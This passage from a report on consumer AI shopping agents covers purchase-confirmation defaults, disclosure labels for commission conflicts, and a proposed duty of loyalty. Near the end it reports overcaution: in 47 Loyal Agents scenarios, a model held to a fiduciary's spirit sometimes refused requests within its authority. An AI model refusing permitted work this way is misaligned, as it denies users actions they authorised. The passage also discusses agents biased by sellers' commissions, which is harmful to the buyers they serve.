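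A new user's agent should begin by asking the user to confirm every purchase in an unfamiliar category, since most people in the study wanted this even in the favourable case. Someone who delegates two purchases a month would need more than a year to supply 30 to 40 answers. A designer could shorten this by asking about a few imagined purchases during setup, then giving real decisions more weight as they accumulate. Once the agent starts buying without asking, it no longer learns which purchases the user would have wanted to confirm, but it can ask afterwards about a small random sample of them.

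### Disclosure and a duty of loyalty

A developer's commissions can influence which offers its agent shows and how much it asks the user. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that no rule requires developers to disclose such conflicts of interest in a standard way.

Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose "algorithmic nutrition labels" in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*. The labels would show which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations, and outside auditors would verify them. Bartholomew and Becher would also let users move their preferences and purchase histories to another agent, and switch off automation for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as gifts.

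They acknowledge that existing disclosure law assumes a person is reading and deliberating. Someone who delegates shopping to save time is unlikely to study a label about the agent, though auditors and competing agents could still use it. Sellers could also use published weights to tailor offers to the ranking. A fixed label may be inaccurate for a language model, since one sentence about price sensitivity changed GPT-4.1's exchange rates so much. If the developer earns a commission on an offer, a notice beside it would be simpler, and the user would be more likely to see it before buying.

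Stanford HAI goes further and proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and companies that deploy consumer agents, especially in fields such as finance and health care. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, supports holding some agents to a higher standard than ordinary sellers because people may trust these agents too much or be unable to judge their work. The charger's owner could not tell whether the agent had searched well.

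Loyalty is hard to define, however. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* treats the lack of a shared definition as a problem to solve. Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes a loyal agent that puts the buyer's stated interests first when choosing a dishwasher. But stated interests are incomplete, so an agent loyal only to them could still buy the $17 charger. A broader duty to serve the user's real interests would cover durability, but the developer would have to decide what those interests are.

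A broad duty could also make agents too cautious. In a set of 47 scenarios from the Loyal Agents project, a model judged by the spirit of a fiduciary's role sometimes refused requests within its authority. The set is small, but it shows that a duty to act for the user can conflict with a duty not to exceed their instructions.

Enforcement is another objection. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* describes an analysis of a US bill on consumers' use of their own agents at large platforms. According to the analysis, violations can be hard to spot, and nobody can yet reliably explain an agent's reasoning. The bill also relies on the Federal Trade Commission, which has become less independent of the president.

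A regulator could detect some favouritism without knowing the agent's reasoning by showing the agent identical offers, swapping which seller pays a commission, and counting how often the choice changes. This test would support a narrower duty not to let sellers' payments affect what an agent recommends or when it asks the user. That duty would be easier to test than loyalty in general, but it would not have prevented the charger purchase, which did not depend on a conflict of interest.
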